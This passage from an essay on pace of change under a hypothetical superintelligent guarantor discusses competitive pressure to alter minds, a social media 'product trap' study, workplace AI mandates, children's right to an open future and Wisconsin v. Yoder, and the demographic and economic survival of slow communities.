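Without the race, the slowest person did equally well under free choice and under the common pace. With it, that person gets −10 under free choice and −9 under the common pace. Free choice still gives a far higher total, so the race is a poor argument for making everybody live at the same speed. It is a better argument for the tax of 2 per unit described earlier. In a population large enough that nobody gets back a noticeable part of their own payment, this tax takes away exactly what a person gains in rank by speeding up.

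The harm also depends on who joins the race. If the fastest person gained nothing from a bigger lead, they would stay at 8. The other two would still speed up, but each would gain 1 by speeding up and lose 1 when the other did, so they would end at −9 and −3, the same as without a race.

### A language that everyone else speaks

Suppose people with altered minds develop a language that conveys in a second what takes ten minutes in English. Someone who learns it alone has nobody to speak it with. Once most people in a workplace have learned it, they hold their meetings in it, and a colleague who speaks only English can't follow them. He is under pressure to learn it even if he doesn't want to get ahead of anyone.

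This kind of change can leave everyone better off. When people all switch to a better language, for example, their gains don't cancel out as they would in a race. But some people may switch only because others have, and may wish that nobody had.

An office of ten people might work in English and include one enthusiast who will learn a new language whatever the others do. The second person will learn it once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who will hold out until all the others have switched. Each person who switches brings in the next, and soon all ten speak the new language. But if the second person is slightly more stubborn and waits for two colleagues instead of one, nobody follows the enthusiast and the office carries on in English.

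The two offices differ only in one person's slight reluctance, yet one switches completely and the other hardly at all. A superintelligence therefore couldn't treat high uptake as a sign that a change suited people, since up to nine of the ten might have preferred the office as it was. It would also have to be careful about whom it approached first, because even under opt-in, persuading one person with an honest description might change the lives of nine others who hadn't asked for any change.

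### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Social media provides some of the best evidence that people can get caught in this way. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) looked for products that people use because others do, even though they would prefer that the products didn't exist. In the summer of 2023 they recruited students from 365 American universities and asked them about spending four weeks without TikTok, Instagram or, for comparison, maps apps.

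The researchers tied the questions to money to encourage honest answers. They first asked students who used the platform how much they would want to be paid to leave it while everyone else stayed. A computer would generate an offer, and a selected student would get it only if it was higher than the amount they had asked for. Students who exaggerated couldn't raise the offer, but might miss one they would have liked.

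The researchers then described a larger study they would run if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. In one version, they would also ask all the other participants to leave in exchange for money. In the other, a single student would decide whether all participants, including that student, left together.

| Situation | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
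|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Leaving when all other participants have been asked to | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

People stay on a platform they would pay to get rid of because leaving alone would be even worse for them, as a rough calculation shows. If a month without TikTok on campus is worth zero, a month in which everybody has it is worth −$24 to the average user. Someone who leaves alone wants a further $55 to make up for it, so a month in which everyone else has TikTok and she doesn't is worth about −$79 to her. For Instagram, the figures are −$6 and −$53.

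Students who didn't use the platforms were already in that last position, so their answers are a useful check. On average, they would pay $65 to have everyone else leave TikTok and $39 to have everyone else leave Instagram, although only 25 students didn't use Instagram. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief on the experiment by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), covers users who would prefer that the platform they use didn't exist. Fear of missing out was the main reason for staying for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

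The averages don't show how much the students disagreed. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay to have everyone leave, compared with 46% of Instagram users. Only 5% wanted to live without maps apps, so the students weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology.

The experiment has several limits:

- Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed.
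- No campus ever left a platform together, because the researchers didn't recruit enough students anywhere. When they asked participants in the Instagram study how likely this was to happen, the average answer was about 45%.
- Students could not give a negative answer about leaving alone. To test this, the researchers assumed that everyone who asked for nothing would actually have paid $210 to leave. The averages were still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.
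- A month's break on one campus is not the same as abolition. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it.

The evidence that such traps exist is fairly strong, but the figures don't reliably show how common they are among older people. Nobody has run a similar experiment on changes to the mind.

In a 2023 draft of the paper, the same researchers asked whether people would prefer Apple to release a new iPhone every year or every other year. Among iPhone owners, 91% chose every other year, as did 94% of everyone else. The question involved no money, and respondents may have been thinking of cost or waste. Still, few owners preferred the yearly releases they were getting.

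### When the old way closes

Cash is an example of an option that can disappear because too few people use it. Suppose a shop with 300 cash customers spends $300 a month, or $1 per customer, on counting, storing and banking its cash. When all but ten have switched to cards, the same $300 comes to $30 per cash customer, and the shop stops taking cash. The customers who switched only wanted to pay more quickly, but the other ten must now get a card or shop elsewhere.

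Paying in cash was as easy as ever for those ten until the shop changed its policy. Someone decided to withdraw the option, so a government can forbid that or pay the shop to keep taking cash. This is harder with a language, since no single person decides that everybody else will stop speaking English.

Two Swiss cantons have written a right to "digital integrity" into their constitutions. Geneva's *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (Grand Conseil de Genève, 2022) gives everyone this right, which includes "le droit à une vie hors ligne", the right to an offline life. Voters approved it in June 2023 with 94% in favour, according to IamExpat's *The right to be offline*. Neuchâtel followed in November 2024, with 91.51% in favour on a turnout of 28.74%, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024).

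The right covers less than its name suggests. According to Swissinfo, it guarantees that state services can never become entirely digital. Supporters in Neuchâtel wanted the administration to keep a human contact person, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel votes on the right to digital integrity*. Campaigners in Zurich have proposed a broader right, which IamExpat describes as offline access to bank accounts, patient records and public transport as well as government services.

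A pensioner could use such rights to insist on a paper form, but not to make her friends arrange dinner by telephone. Voters also approved the principle while many people still used counters and paper, and they might be less generous if they were paying to keep an office open for a dozen people.

### Pressure to use AI at work

Many workers already feel pressure to adopt a fast-moving technology. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers were to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure productivity by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed per month.

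They reached the target in the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output changed little when the officer announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

The target applied equally to developers who didn't use AI. A developer who produced 21 pull requests in April 2026 matched the average from a year earlier, but produced less than half the current average. The extra output also meant that each code reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

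He and colleagues did not measure whether developers felt pressured. The company was also unusually well placed to meet such a target, because it didn't limit how much its staff could use AI tools. Other employers have been more forceful. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Some employers require staff to use a certain number of tokens, the units of text that AI systems process, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

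Some workers respond to pressure to use AI by pretending to use it. In a Howdy.com survey of more than 1,000 American professionals, reported by HR Dive, 75% said their employer expected them to use AI. One in five felt pressured to use it in situations they were unsure about, and one in six sometimes pretended to use it. The exact figures deserve some caution because a company ran the survey.

Young people report a similar mixture of use and reluctance. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, found that 52% of students thought they would need to know how to use AI in further education. Among young adults with jobs, 48% said the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits, while 15% said the opposite. The Walton Family Foundation, which helped run the survey, reports that 51% of the age group used AI at least weekly, and that the share who felt angry about it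 rose from 22% to 31% in a year.

These answers are consistent with people using AI to keep up with others, but they don't prove it. A student may be angry about AI because she fears for her future job, and use it because it saves her time. It would be better to ask people, as the social media researchers did, whether they would give up AI if everybody else did too.

### When pressure makes a choice unfree

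An engineer who takes up AI because her employer will otherwise dismiss her is responding to a threat meant to change what she does. Suppose instead that her colleagues take up faster minds because they enjoy them, and after a few years no firm will hire anyone who thinks at her speed. She may lose just as much by refusing, but nobody made refusal worse in order to influence her.

On one view, only the threat makes her choice unfree. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that when other people limit your options, your choice is still voluntary if they had a right to act as they did. He thought this even of someone who must choose between an unpleasant job and starvation. Since the engineer's colleagues had a right to improve their own minds, he would presumably say that she is free to improve hers or not.

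That seems too quick, because it makes her freedom depend only on how other people behaved and not on the options she has left. Whether someone threatened her matters for deciding whom to blame or stop. But a guarantor also has to decide how much weight to give her consent, and for that it needs to know what would happen if she said no. If she asks for a permanent change to her mind only because she can't otherwise earn a living, her request is weak evidence that she wants the change.

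The guarantor could ask whether a person would still want a change if nobody else had made it. This test is too strict on its own. Someone who moves to London and learns English would fail it, and so would almost anyone who has bought a telephone, but we don't usually think of these people as unfree. They responded reasonably to what other people were doing, and most of them could have managed without the change. A fairer rule would be to worry when a person fails this test and would also be badly off if they refused. The guarantor should then try to improve life without the change first, and carry out the change only if the person still wants it.

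Some pressure lies between a threat and an accident. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand for a product by making life worse for people who don't use it. For instance, people without an account can't read comments on TikTok or full threads on X. One way to judge such a feature is to ask whether the company would keep it if it had no effect on how many people joined. If not, the company is making refusal worse to change people's minds, much as the employer did. A guarantor could forbid this without stopping anyone from using a platform.

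A superintelligence would have to apply the same standard to itself. A shop that stops taking cash can say it couldn't afford to continue. That excuse would be much less convincing if a superintelligence with enormous resources closed the last place where people could see an unaltered doctor.

### What a superintelligence could do about the pressure

The simplest remedy is to keep old options running. Where an option needs only labour and materials, a superintelligence could supply it almost indefinitely. It could run a ticket office for one passenger, or convert cash into electronic payment at the till so that shops had no reason to refuse cash. This would preserve most options that would otherwise be withdrawn, although people who want to speak to a human official would still need a human willing to do the job.

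A superintelligence would help less with network effects, because it can't replace the people who have left. It could interpret between English and the new language, but the man in the office would still be slow to answer. He might do better among others who had kept English. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. People valued other social apps substantially more if everyone left TikTok together than if only they left. An alternative can become attractive when enough people move to it together, and a superintelligence would be very good at coordinating such a move.

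Races for rank need a different approach, such as hiding people's choices from their rivals so that nobody speeds up merely because they see others doing so. This works best when the sign of status has little to do with performance. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles that some people find embarrassing. Apple could remove the embarrassment by making all bubbles the same colour. A faster mind would be much harder to hide from colleagues who talk to its owner every day. Secrecy could also make a race worse if people suspected that everyone else had already sped up.

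A more promising approach is to let people agree to go slower together. In the three-person race, everyone, including the fastest, would gain 1 by returning to their own best pace. But each would then gain 1 by secretly speeding up again, so someone would need to enforce the agreement. Parents who agree to keep phones from their children face much the same problem, as would students who agreed to leave TikTok. Users still wanted to be paid $39 on average to leave when everyone else had been asked to, and Bursztyn and colleagues warn that coordination alone may not be enough to free them.

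Some of these researchers have founded a company, Nomo, to encourage people to spend time away from social media together. They say it is an open question whether many people will adopt such schemes. A superintelligence could make the schemes more attractive by having promises take effect only once enough people had signed, and by reliably checking that people kept them.

How much the promise helps depends on how many people sign it. Suppose the slower two promise to stay at 1 and 3, but the fastest refuses and stays at 9. The slower two get −10 and −4, the same as in the race, because each loses as much in rank to the fastest person as they gain by living at a comfortable speed. The fastest person's result rises from 11 to 13. It would have risen only to 12 if they had signed too, so they have a reason to stay out and let the others promise. In a larger group of the same kind, a promise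 helps the people who sign only if each of them can count on more than half of the others to sign.

The slower people might therefore want to make the promise compulsory. A rule that kept everyone at their best pace would leave the fastest person slightly better off than the race did, with 12 instead of 11. The most serious objection is that a majority can choose a much stricter rule. Suppose the slower two vote for a limit of 4. The slowest stays at 2, the middle person stays at 4, and the fastest must drop from 9 to 4. The slower two gain 5 each, while the fastest loses 25. Most of that loss has nothing to do with rank, because this person would lose 16 by living at 4 instead of 8 even if they never compared themselves with anyone.

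A superintelligence could enforce promises to limit how people change, but only on those who have made them, and help those people find others who want the same limits. If every player in an orchestra had agreed to keep unaltered hands, musicians could audition without competing to have faster hands, and a violinist who wanted faster hands could join another orchestra. This would be better than trying to forbid only the part of people's speed that comes from competing with others. To do that, a superintelligence would have to judge how much of someone's wish to think faster comes from a love of mathematics and how much from a desire to beat other mathematicians. Even if it judged correctly, it would be deciding how fast each person really wanted to live, which is very close to assigning them a pace.

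## Children, who cannot yet choose a pace

The proposal that each person should choose their own pace of change doesn't cover the first part of life, because a baby can't choose. A violinist who wants to keep her unaltered hands can say so, and a superintelligence can take her at her word. But someone else has to decide what a child learns, which treatments the child gets and whether anyone alters the child's mind. Some of those decisions will be impossible to undo by the time the child is old enough to object.

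Waiting until the child grows up can be as final as making a change now. Surgeons prefer to give deaf children cochlear implants early, because a brain that gets no spoken language in its first years has trouble making sense of speech later. Other changes may also work best, or only, in a brain that is still forming.

Two invented children, Ruth and Leo, are born in 2050. Ruth's parents live in the village that stops at 2026. Leo's parents live in a city near the frontier, and in his first year they have his mind altered so that he thinks ten times as fast as an ordinary child. At eighteen Ruth can move to the city, and Leo may be able to slow his mind down, but neither can go back and have a childhood like the other's. If Leo is glad of his speed, that may be only because his parents gave him a mind that enjoys it.

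### Asking someone who has no view yet

In his essay on CEV, Yudkowsky thinks it might go badly wrong if a superintelligence tried to work out what a baby would want and then did that. The aim of becoming a human adult comes from a child's genes and parents, not from anything in the mind of a six-month-old. An AI that extended only the infant's own wishes might produce an enormously powerful infant rather than an adult. Yudkowsky allows that people of the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with this, but to him it looks like "following philosophy off a cliff". It is one of his reasons for starting from the wishes of humanity as a whole.

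Another idea is to give children a representative. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, some philosophers argue that children should have the same legal and moral status as adults. One version of the argument, from 1980, is that children could borrow the abilities they lack from people with a duty to help them. A superintelligence could give every baby a highly capable agent, who would notice neglect or argue against a risky operation. The agent would be less useful for choosing a pace, because agents need to know what their clients want, and Ruth, at six months, wants milk and company but has no wishes about pace.

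Too much outside control also harms the relationship between parent and child. The encyclopedia describes a common defence of parental rights, in which close family life depends on parents making real decisions. On this view, if the state makes most of them, parents merely carry out its will, and both they and the child lose some of the intimacy that makes the relationship valuable. A superintelligence that corrected every parental mistake would leave parents even less to decide and so take away more of that intimacy.

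### The right to an open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which limits what parents may decide for them. Under this right, other people may not settle a child's important choices before the child is able to make them. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) sets out Feinberg's argument and then criticises it.

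Feinberg thought children hold some adult rights in trust. A two-month-old can't yet use the right to walk down a public street, but cutting off the baby's legs would violate that right in advance. Likewise, adults have a right to choose their own work and religion, so parents should not close off those choices beforehand.

How much a child's right to an open future demands of parents depends on how open that future has to be. Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should grow up with as many options as possible, and by that standard both Ruth's parents and Leo's fail. Elsewhere he wrote only of keeping certain key options open. Most philosophers who use the idea ask for a reasonable range of options, and both families might meet that standard if Ruth learns enough to make a life elsewhere and Leo can still enjoy the company of ordinary people. The least demanding version protects only the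 ability to think and decide for oneself, which Ruth and Leo may both have.

Millum thinks Feinberg's reasoning leads to the most demanding version, because it gives no basis for treating some options as more important than others. That version has absurd results. Adults have a right to publish newspapers and broadcast their political opinions, so parents or the state would have to give every child the means to do so. A superintelligence might be able to afford this, but Millum also gives an example that doesn't depend on money. A mother takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but offers no music lessons and one language fewer. She has closed off some of his options, but few people would say she has violated his rights.

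Millum also finds a gap in the argument. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If someone lends you a pen today, you may take it even if he would have refused yesterday and will refuse tomorrow. A baby has not decided anything yet, and its future decisions do not bind us yet. Feinberg's example of cutting off a baby's legs does not show otherwise, because doing so is also an assault on the baby now.

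A later article, *No right to an open future* (Millum, 2025), goes further and argues that no distinctive right of this kind exists. The child's interests or other familiar rights are enough to support any sound claims that people make in its name. This seems right, and it doesn't leave parents free to do as they like. Ruth will have interests at thirty whether or not anyone calls them rights, and her parents can damage those interests today. But a guarantor can't work out from the phrase "open future" which of her options matter most.

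Philosophers have cited the child's right to an open future mainly against parents who want to alter their children. *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child’s Right to an Open Future* (Lotz, 2006) notes that people use it to oppose cloning and genetic engineering, although they disagree about how these would threaten a child's future. The right counts at least as much against parents who refuse changes, because refusing an alteration, like making one, may close some paths and open others.

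### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

The best-known legal dispute about these questions involved a community that preferred slow change. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen. Three fathers, two from the Old Order Amish and one from a related Mennonite church, took their children out after the eighth grade, at fourteen and fifteen. A county court fined each father $5, according to the edited judgment in Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*.

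The Amish parents accepted teaching in reading, writing and arithmetic, but objected to high school because it taught competition and worldly success and took teenagers away from the community in the years when they learned farm work and prepared for adult baptism. Scholars of religion and education testified that compulsory high school could threaten the survival of Amish communities. Wisconsin accepted that the parents were sincere, but argued that some of the children would leave the Amish and need the extra schooling.

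In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to one with two justices taking no part, that the Constitution's protection of religion prevented Wisconsin from requiring Amish parents to send their children to high school until sixteen. The majority thought the law would force the Amish either to join the wider society or to move somewhere more tolerant. They called the state's worry about children who leave the community "highly speculative", since nobody had shown that such people became a burden.

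Justice Byron White agreed with the result but worried more about those children. Morgan (1986), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, reports White's observation that many young Amish left and had to make their way like everybody else. White said the case would have been different if the parents had refused all schooling. Feinberg also accepted the result, because he thought that two years of school mattered little to the child but might be crucial to Amish survival. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future*, finds this conclusion strange coming from Feinberg. Bandman asks how many teenagers who leave school after the eighth grade ever go back, but gives no figure.

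The reasoning in *Yoder* would protect Ruth's village less each year. The gap between what Wisconsin required and what the Amish accepted was one or two years of school. If the village still teaches the 2026 school syllabus when Ruth is fourteen, the gap will be everything people have learned since. A child who leaves will then need far more help, even though the village has not changed.

The judgment also covers only religious communities. The majority said the writer Henry David Thoreau would not have qualified, because his reasons for rejecting the values of his time and living alone by Walden Pond were personal and philosophical. Villagers who just prefer the life of 2026 are in the same position. A guarantor would need a good reason to copy this distinction, because Ruth's prospects outside are the same whether or not her parents stopped at 2026 for religious reasons.

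### What the children thought

Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the other justices had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. He wrote that a child who missed high school might be "forever barred" from the new and amazing diversity of the modern world. He argued that if a child was mature enough to disagree with the parents, the court should find out what the child wanted.

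According to the legal education site Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, Douglas agreed with the judgment for the Amish as it applied to Frieda Yoder, who had testified about her views, but dissented about the two children who had not. Foster (2009) notes in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* that three justices explicitly disagreed with him. Justice Potter Stewart pointed out that nothing in the record suggested the children's religious beliefs differed from their parents'.

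International law has since moved somewhat closer to Douglas's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives children who can form their own views a right to express those views in all matters that affect them. It also makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. Most countries have ratified it, but the United States has not.

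Asking children is better than not asking, but their answers may do little to settle what should be done. Bandman describes a fourteen-year-old boy with a cleft palate whose father believed in mental healing and refused surgery for him. The boy agreed with his father, so he would have remained disfigured even after the kind of hearing Douglas wanted.

A fifteen-year-old may also hesitate to contradict her parents in a courtroom. A superintelligence could talk to Ruth in private, over several years, and would notice if she was only reciting what she had been taught. It could do the same with Leo, who has as much reason to praise the life his parents gave him. But both children's sincere opinions would come largely from their upbringing.

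### A change that works only in infancy

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2003 criticism of Feinberg by Claudia Mills, who argued that parents can't avoid steering their children, since a child who spends her afternoons at the piano can't spend them on a farm. Amish children seem to outsiders to have few options because they are unlikely to become doctors or scientists, but their parents see options in farming, blacksmithing and woodworking, which a city child is just as unlikely to take up. Mills would therefore speak of options that parents encourage or discourage, rather than options that are open or closed. She also thinks Feinberg cares too much about the future adult and too little about the child's life now.

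Some choices, however, permanently close an option. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people whose parents had them baptised as infants. Its leader offers to baptise a man's six-month-old daughter at home, free and with no further obligation, and the father refuses. If children had a right to as many options as possible, his refusal would violate it, because she can never join. Yet most people would think the decision was his to make.

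Hardly anyone minds being unable to join a small sect, so a stronger example is a loss that more people would care about. Suppose a harmless procedure gives a person a new sense as rich as hearing, but works only in the first two years of life. Ruth's parents refuse it and Leo's accept it. Refusing now looks more serious, since Ruth may badly want the sense one day. Accepting also rules something out, because Leo can never have grown up without the sense. If parents could choose any combination of ten such procedures, a child could start life in 2^10 = 1,024 different ways but would get only one.

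A superintelligence might suggest performing the procedure if it forecasts a better than even chance that the child will want the sense at eighteen. This rule treats missing a sense you want as exactly as bad as having one you don't. The forecast also depends on where the child grows up. If, say, 10% of people who grow up in the village would want the sense, compared with 90% in the city, the superintelligence would leave the village babies alone and alter the city babies, which is what their parents would have done anyway.

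A good forecaster could identify many of the one in ten in each place who will feel differently, which would be an improvement. But it couldn't determine whether the rest are content because the choice was right or because they grew up with it. Being glad afterwards is weak evidence that a decision was right when the decision also shaped the person's standards, as it does for adults who alter their own minds.

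The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had a different worry about children like Leo. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* explains that he thought people who learned their parents had chosen their genes might come to see their own bodies and lives differently, even if those genes had done little. But Ruth could have the same problem. Once the procedure exists and is free, her parents have chosen her senses too by declining it, so neither child can attribute the result to chance.

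It seems reasonable to let parents decide on a change that can only be made in infancy if it mainly brings new abilities, as the father decided about the baptism. They should have less freedom over changes that would make a child content with whatever the parents had chosen. For example, a couple in the city might want a son who could never tire of speed, and a couple in the village might want a daughter with no curiosity. A guarantor should refuse both requests, because either change would take away the child's ability to disagree.

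### Children who go out of date

Leo's parents may hope that his speed will give him a lasting advantage. The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that genetic enhancements would give children one. He points out in *Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) that gene editing can't yet safely enhance anyone, so people who think enhancement is worth discussing must assume that the technology will improve quickly. But if it does, each year's babies will get better edits than the last year's, and every edited child will eventually be out of date.

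How much this matters depends on the rate of improvement. Suppose the edits raise some useful ability, and each year's version gives a fixed percentage more of it than the one before.

| Yearly improvement | Advantage of a sibling born 5 years later | Advantage of someone born 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 5% | 28% | 165% |
| 20% | 149% | 3,734% |

If the edits improved by 1% a year, Leo would hardly notice. At 20%, his younger sister would have about two and a half times as much of the ability as he does, and the people applying for jobs when he is forty would have about 38 times as much. His parents could ask for the older edit for her so that the children could grow up as equals, but then she would start life with an edit that was five years out of date.

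Schaefer (2019), in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, disputes Sparrow's assumption that progress would be so fast. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls the assumption speculative, but acknowledges that Sparrow takes care not to say that rapid progress is likely. This objection is a good one for now, when the first babies with edited DNA are still children, but it is weaker if a superintelligence is doing the research.

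Even then, edits to babies might improve more slowly than other technology. An edit meant to give people better judgement at forty takes forty years to test, unless the superintelligence can predict the result from biology alone. And if adults can upgrade as easily as babies, it doesn't matter when Leo was born. He would face the usual pressure to keep up, but he could upgrade in response. Obsolescence is a serious problem mainly for changes that people can make only at the start of life, when no one can consult the child.

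Being out of date matters mainly where people compete, as they do for jobs. Ruth has an advantage in the village, where nobody is faster than she is merely because they are younger. She would lose it if she moved to the city, where she would trail every age group.

### Parents who agree to wait

Many parents in the city might prefer a slower start for their children but not want them to be the only ones who start slowly. Parents already have this problem with phones and social media, which usually reach children before anyone has agreed on a suitable age.

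Some parents have tried to delay their children's use of technology together. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about fourteen. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the child's year group have signed, so no family has to go first. But ten families may not be enough. If only ten sign in a year group of 80 children, a child from one of those families with five friends chosen at random has about a 54% chance that none of the friends' families signed. The pledge works much better if groups of friends sign together.

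Australia has delayed children's use of social media by law. Since December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under sixteen from having accounts. In January 2026 the Australian government said that the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, which suggests that companies can act quickly when they risk heavy fines. But this figure is for accounts, and some children may have several or may have opened new ones since. It also doesn't measure whether children are happier.

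A child who waits for a phone loses little permanently. Someone who gets a first phone at fourteen can use it as well as anyone within weeks. These schemes are therefore encouraging for changes that can wait, including most changes that a superintelligence could offer to a healthy child. They are a poor guide to the infancy-only sense, because if every family on a street promised to refuse it, the parents would be making a permanent decision for all their children at once.

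### What the designs provide for children

If a design relies on people's freedom to leave, its designers have to explain how children come to have that freedom. Nozick acknowledged in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that someone must make sure children learn what other ways of life exist, yet a community may think it important that its young people never hear of a very different one a hundred miles away. He did not work out a solution. Ruth's village could probably survive a plain account of the alternatives, but it would have more trouble with a vivid one. Nozick does not say who would write the account.

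Alexander gives the common authority, which he calls UniGov, much more to do. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, he imagines conservative Christians who start a community and then have a daughter who is an atheist and a lesbian. As soon as she decides to leave, she can get a free ticket out at a nearby UniGov embassy. If anybody tries to stop her or threatens her family, UniGov destroys the city.

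Alexander recognises that this isn't enough, because a child may be too young to know that she can leave, or may feel that leaving would betray her parents. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a representative to teach every child a compulsory class. The children learn about the other communities, the basics of the wider world and where to ask for a way out. They are told that their options include a neutral capital that accepts anyone, and that people with enough supporters can have a ship and found their own community.

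A slow community might keep its children if the class were short and factual. But the Amish parents in *Yoder* feared that even two years of ordinary high school would draw their children away, and Ruth could easily find a teacher sent by a superintelligence more interesting than anyone she has ever met. It would help if the teacher were a human who had left the village and still liked it. The class should be compulsory in the city as well, because Leo might otherwise never hear of people who live slowly by choice.

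Alexander doesn't say how old the daughter must be to emigrate. A nine-year-old should not be able to leave the same day she argues with her parents, unless she is in danger. In other cases, a waiting period of some months would show whether her wish to leave lasts. He also doesn't list the laws on child-rearing. One of them should cover deadly illness, since a girl who dies of leukaemia at seven will never choose a pace. Courts already tend to overrule parents who refuse treatment when a child's life is at stake, and are more reluctant in less serious cases. The village could accept such a law and remain much as it was, because the adults could still grow old together. The decision about ageing can wait until Ruth is old enough to make it.

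Yudkowsky mentions a different kind of rule that humanity might adopt, which would set a range of acceptable starting points for a mind and require any mind outside the range to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, would have to become an eighteen-year-old "before deciding where to go from there". He treats whether an adult could later choose to become six again as a separate question.

The village could easily follow this rule, since its children already grow from six to eighteen. The city would find it much harder. If the rule forbids large alterations before eighteen, Leo's parents can't speed up his mind. If it allows them, eighteen becomes a much less useful threshold. A child who thinks ten times as fast from birth will have done eighteen years' worth of thinking by the age of about 22 months, but will have had less than two years of meals, illnesses and contact with other people.

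The Golden Oecumene uses tests as well as age. Young people must pass an examination of their minds before they receive the full powers of an adult. In the hero Phaethon's family, most people are not allowed to take it until their eighties, most fail at least twice, and many have to wait until they are a hundred. Phaethon's father lets him try five years early, and relatives criticise him for it. Testing suits a society where children develop at very different speeds, and it would be a sensible condition for granting dangerous powers.

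The test would be a terrible condition for leaving home. Villagers who refuse treatment for ageing would mostly die before anyone let them take it, so Ruth might live her whole life as a legal child. She should only need to understand roughly what she is leaving and where she is going, which many people can do at sixteen. The guarantor could also let her spend a year in the city first, with no alterations and a guaranteed place at home afterwards. A year might be too short to judge the city, but it would teach her more about it than any class could. The villagers might dislike this arrangement most, because the village's future would depend on how many of its children came back.

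## Whether slow communities can last beside fast ones

An archipelago offers a real choice of pace only while it still has slow communities. If Ruth spends a year in the city and decides to stay, the village that stops at 2026 can easily spare her. But if most of her generation does the same, the village will be gone within a lifetime, and people born later won't be able to choose it.

To last, a slow community has to replace the members who die or leave. It needs enough resources, above all land, to live in its own way, and it has to be safe from violence and disease. It usually needs something useful to exchange with outsiders, since few communities make everything they use. It also has to keep control of its own rules, because a village that adopts the city's rules to survive is no longer a slow community. Meeting one of these five conditions can make another harder to meet, as simple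 arithmetic about members and resources shows.

### How many children have to stay

If half of all children are girls, every child reaches adulthood, and nobody joins from outside, the size of the next generation is the size of this one multiplied by half the number of children per woman and by the share of children who stay. With six children per woman, of whom 85% stay, each generation is 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 times the size of the last. With two children per woman and the same share staying, the multiplier is 0.85, and a village of 2,600 people shrinks to about 980 in six generations.

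| Children per woman | 85% stay | 60% stay | 35% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 2.55 | 1.80 | 1.05 |

A community that averages six children per woman can lose almost two-thirds of its young people without shrinking. At two children per woman, it shrinks unless newcomers replace everyone who leaves. A village of people who want small families and an old-fashioned life would therefore depend on recruits, such as city people who have tired of fast change.

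Even a growing village might become a smaller share of the world's population. If nobody in the city dies of old age, each child there adds to the population instead of replacing someone, so the city grows even if its families are small. Uploads might copy themselves in an afternoon. A falling share needn't affect villagers' daily lives, but it would matter if the archipelago decided common questions by popular vote.

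### Growing richer with a shrinking share

Suppose that slow communities start with 10% of all wealth and that their wealth grows by 2% a year, while everyone else's grows by 10%. After 50 years, the slow communities have about 2.7 times what they started with (1.02^50), and everyone else has about 117 times (1.10^50). The slow communities' share of all wealth has dropped from 10% to about 0.25%.

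For most purposes, the 2.7-fold growth in wealth matters more than the 0.25% share. If bread costs the same as before, a family with 2.7 times its old wealth can buy 2.7 times as much. The share matters for things that are sold to the highest bidder and are hard to make more of, such as good farmland. Suppose a farm costs ten years of a slow family's income today. If the family's income grows by 2% a year and land prices keep up with fast communities' wealth, the same farm will cost about 436 years of income in 50 years.

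A family that already owns its farm may still have to pay tax on it. An annual tax of 1% of the market price would equal a tenth of the family's income at the start and more than four times its income after 50 years. The family would have to sell, even though nobody meant to force it out. Lawmakers can prevent this fairly easily. American states already tax much farmland on its value for farming instead of the price a developer would pay, and a guarantor could do the same for slow communities.

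The large families that keep up a community's numbers also strain its resources. Over fifty years, or about two generations, a community with six children per woman and 85% of them staying would grow to 6.5 times its size. If its wealth grew only 2.7 times, each person would have about 41% of what their grandparents had. With two children per woman, each person would be 3.7 times as rich, but the community would be 28% smaller and still shrinking.

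### The Amish

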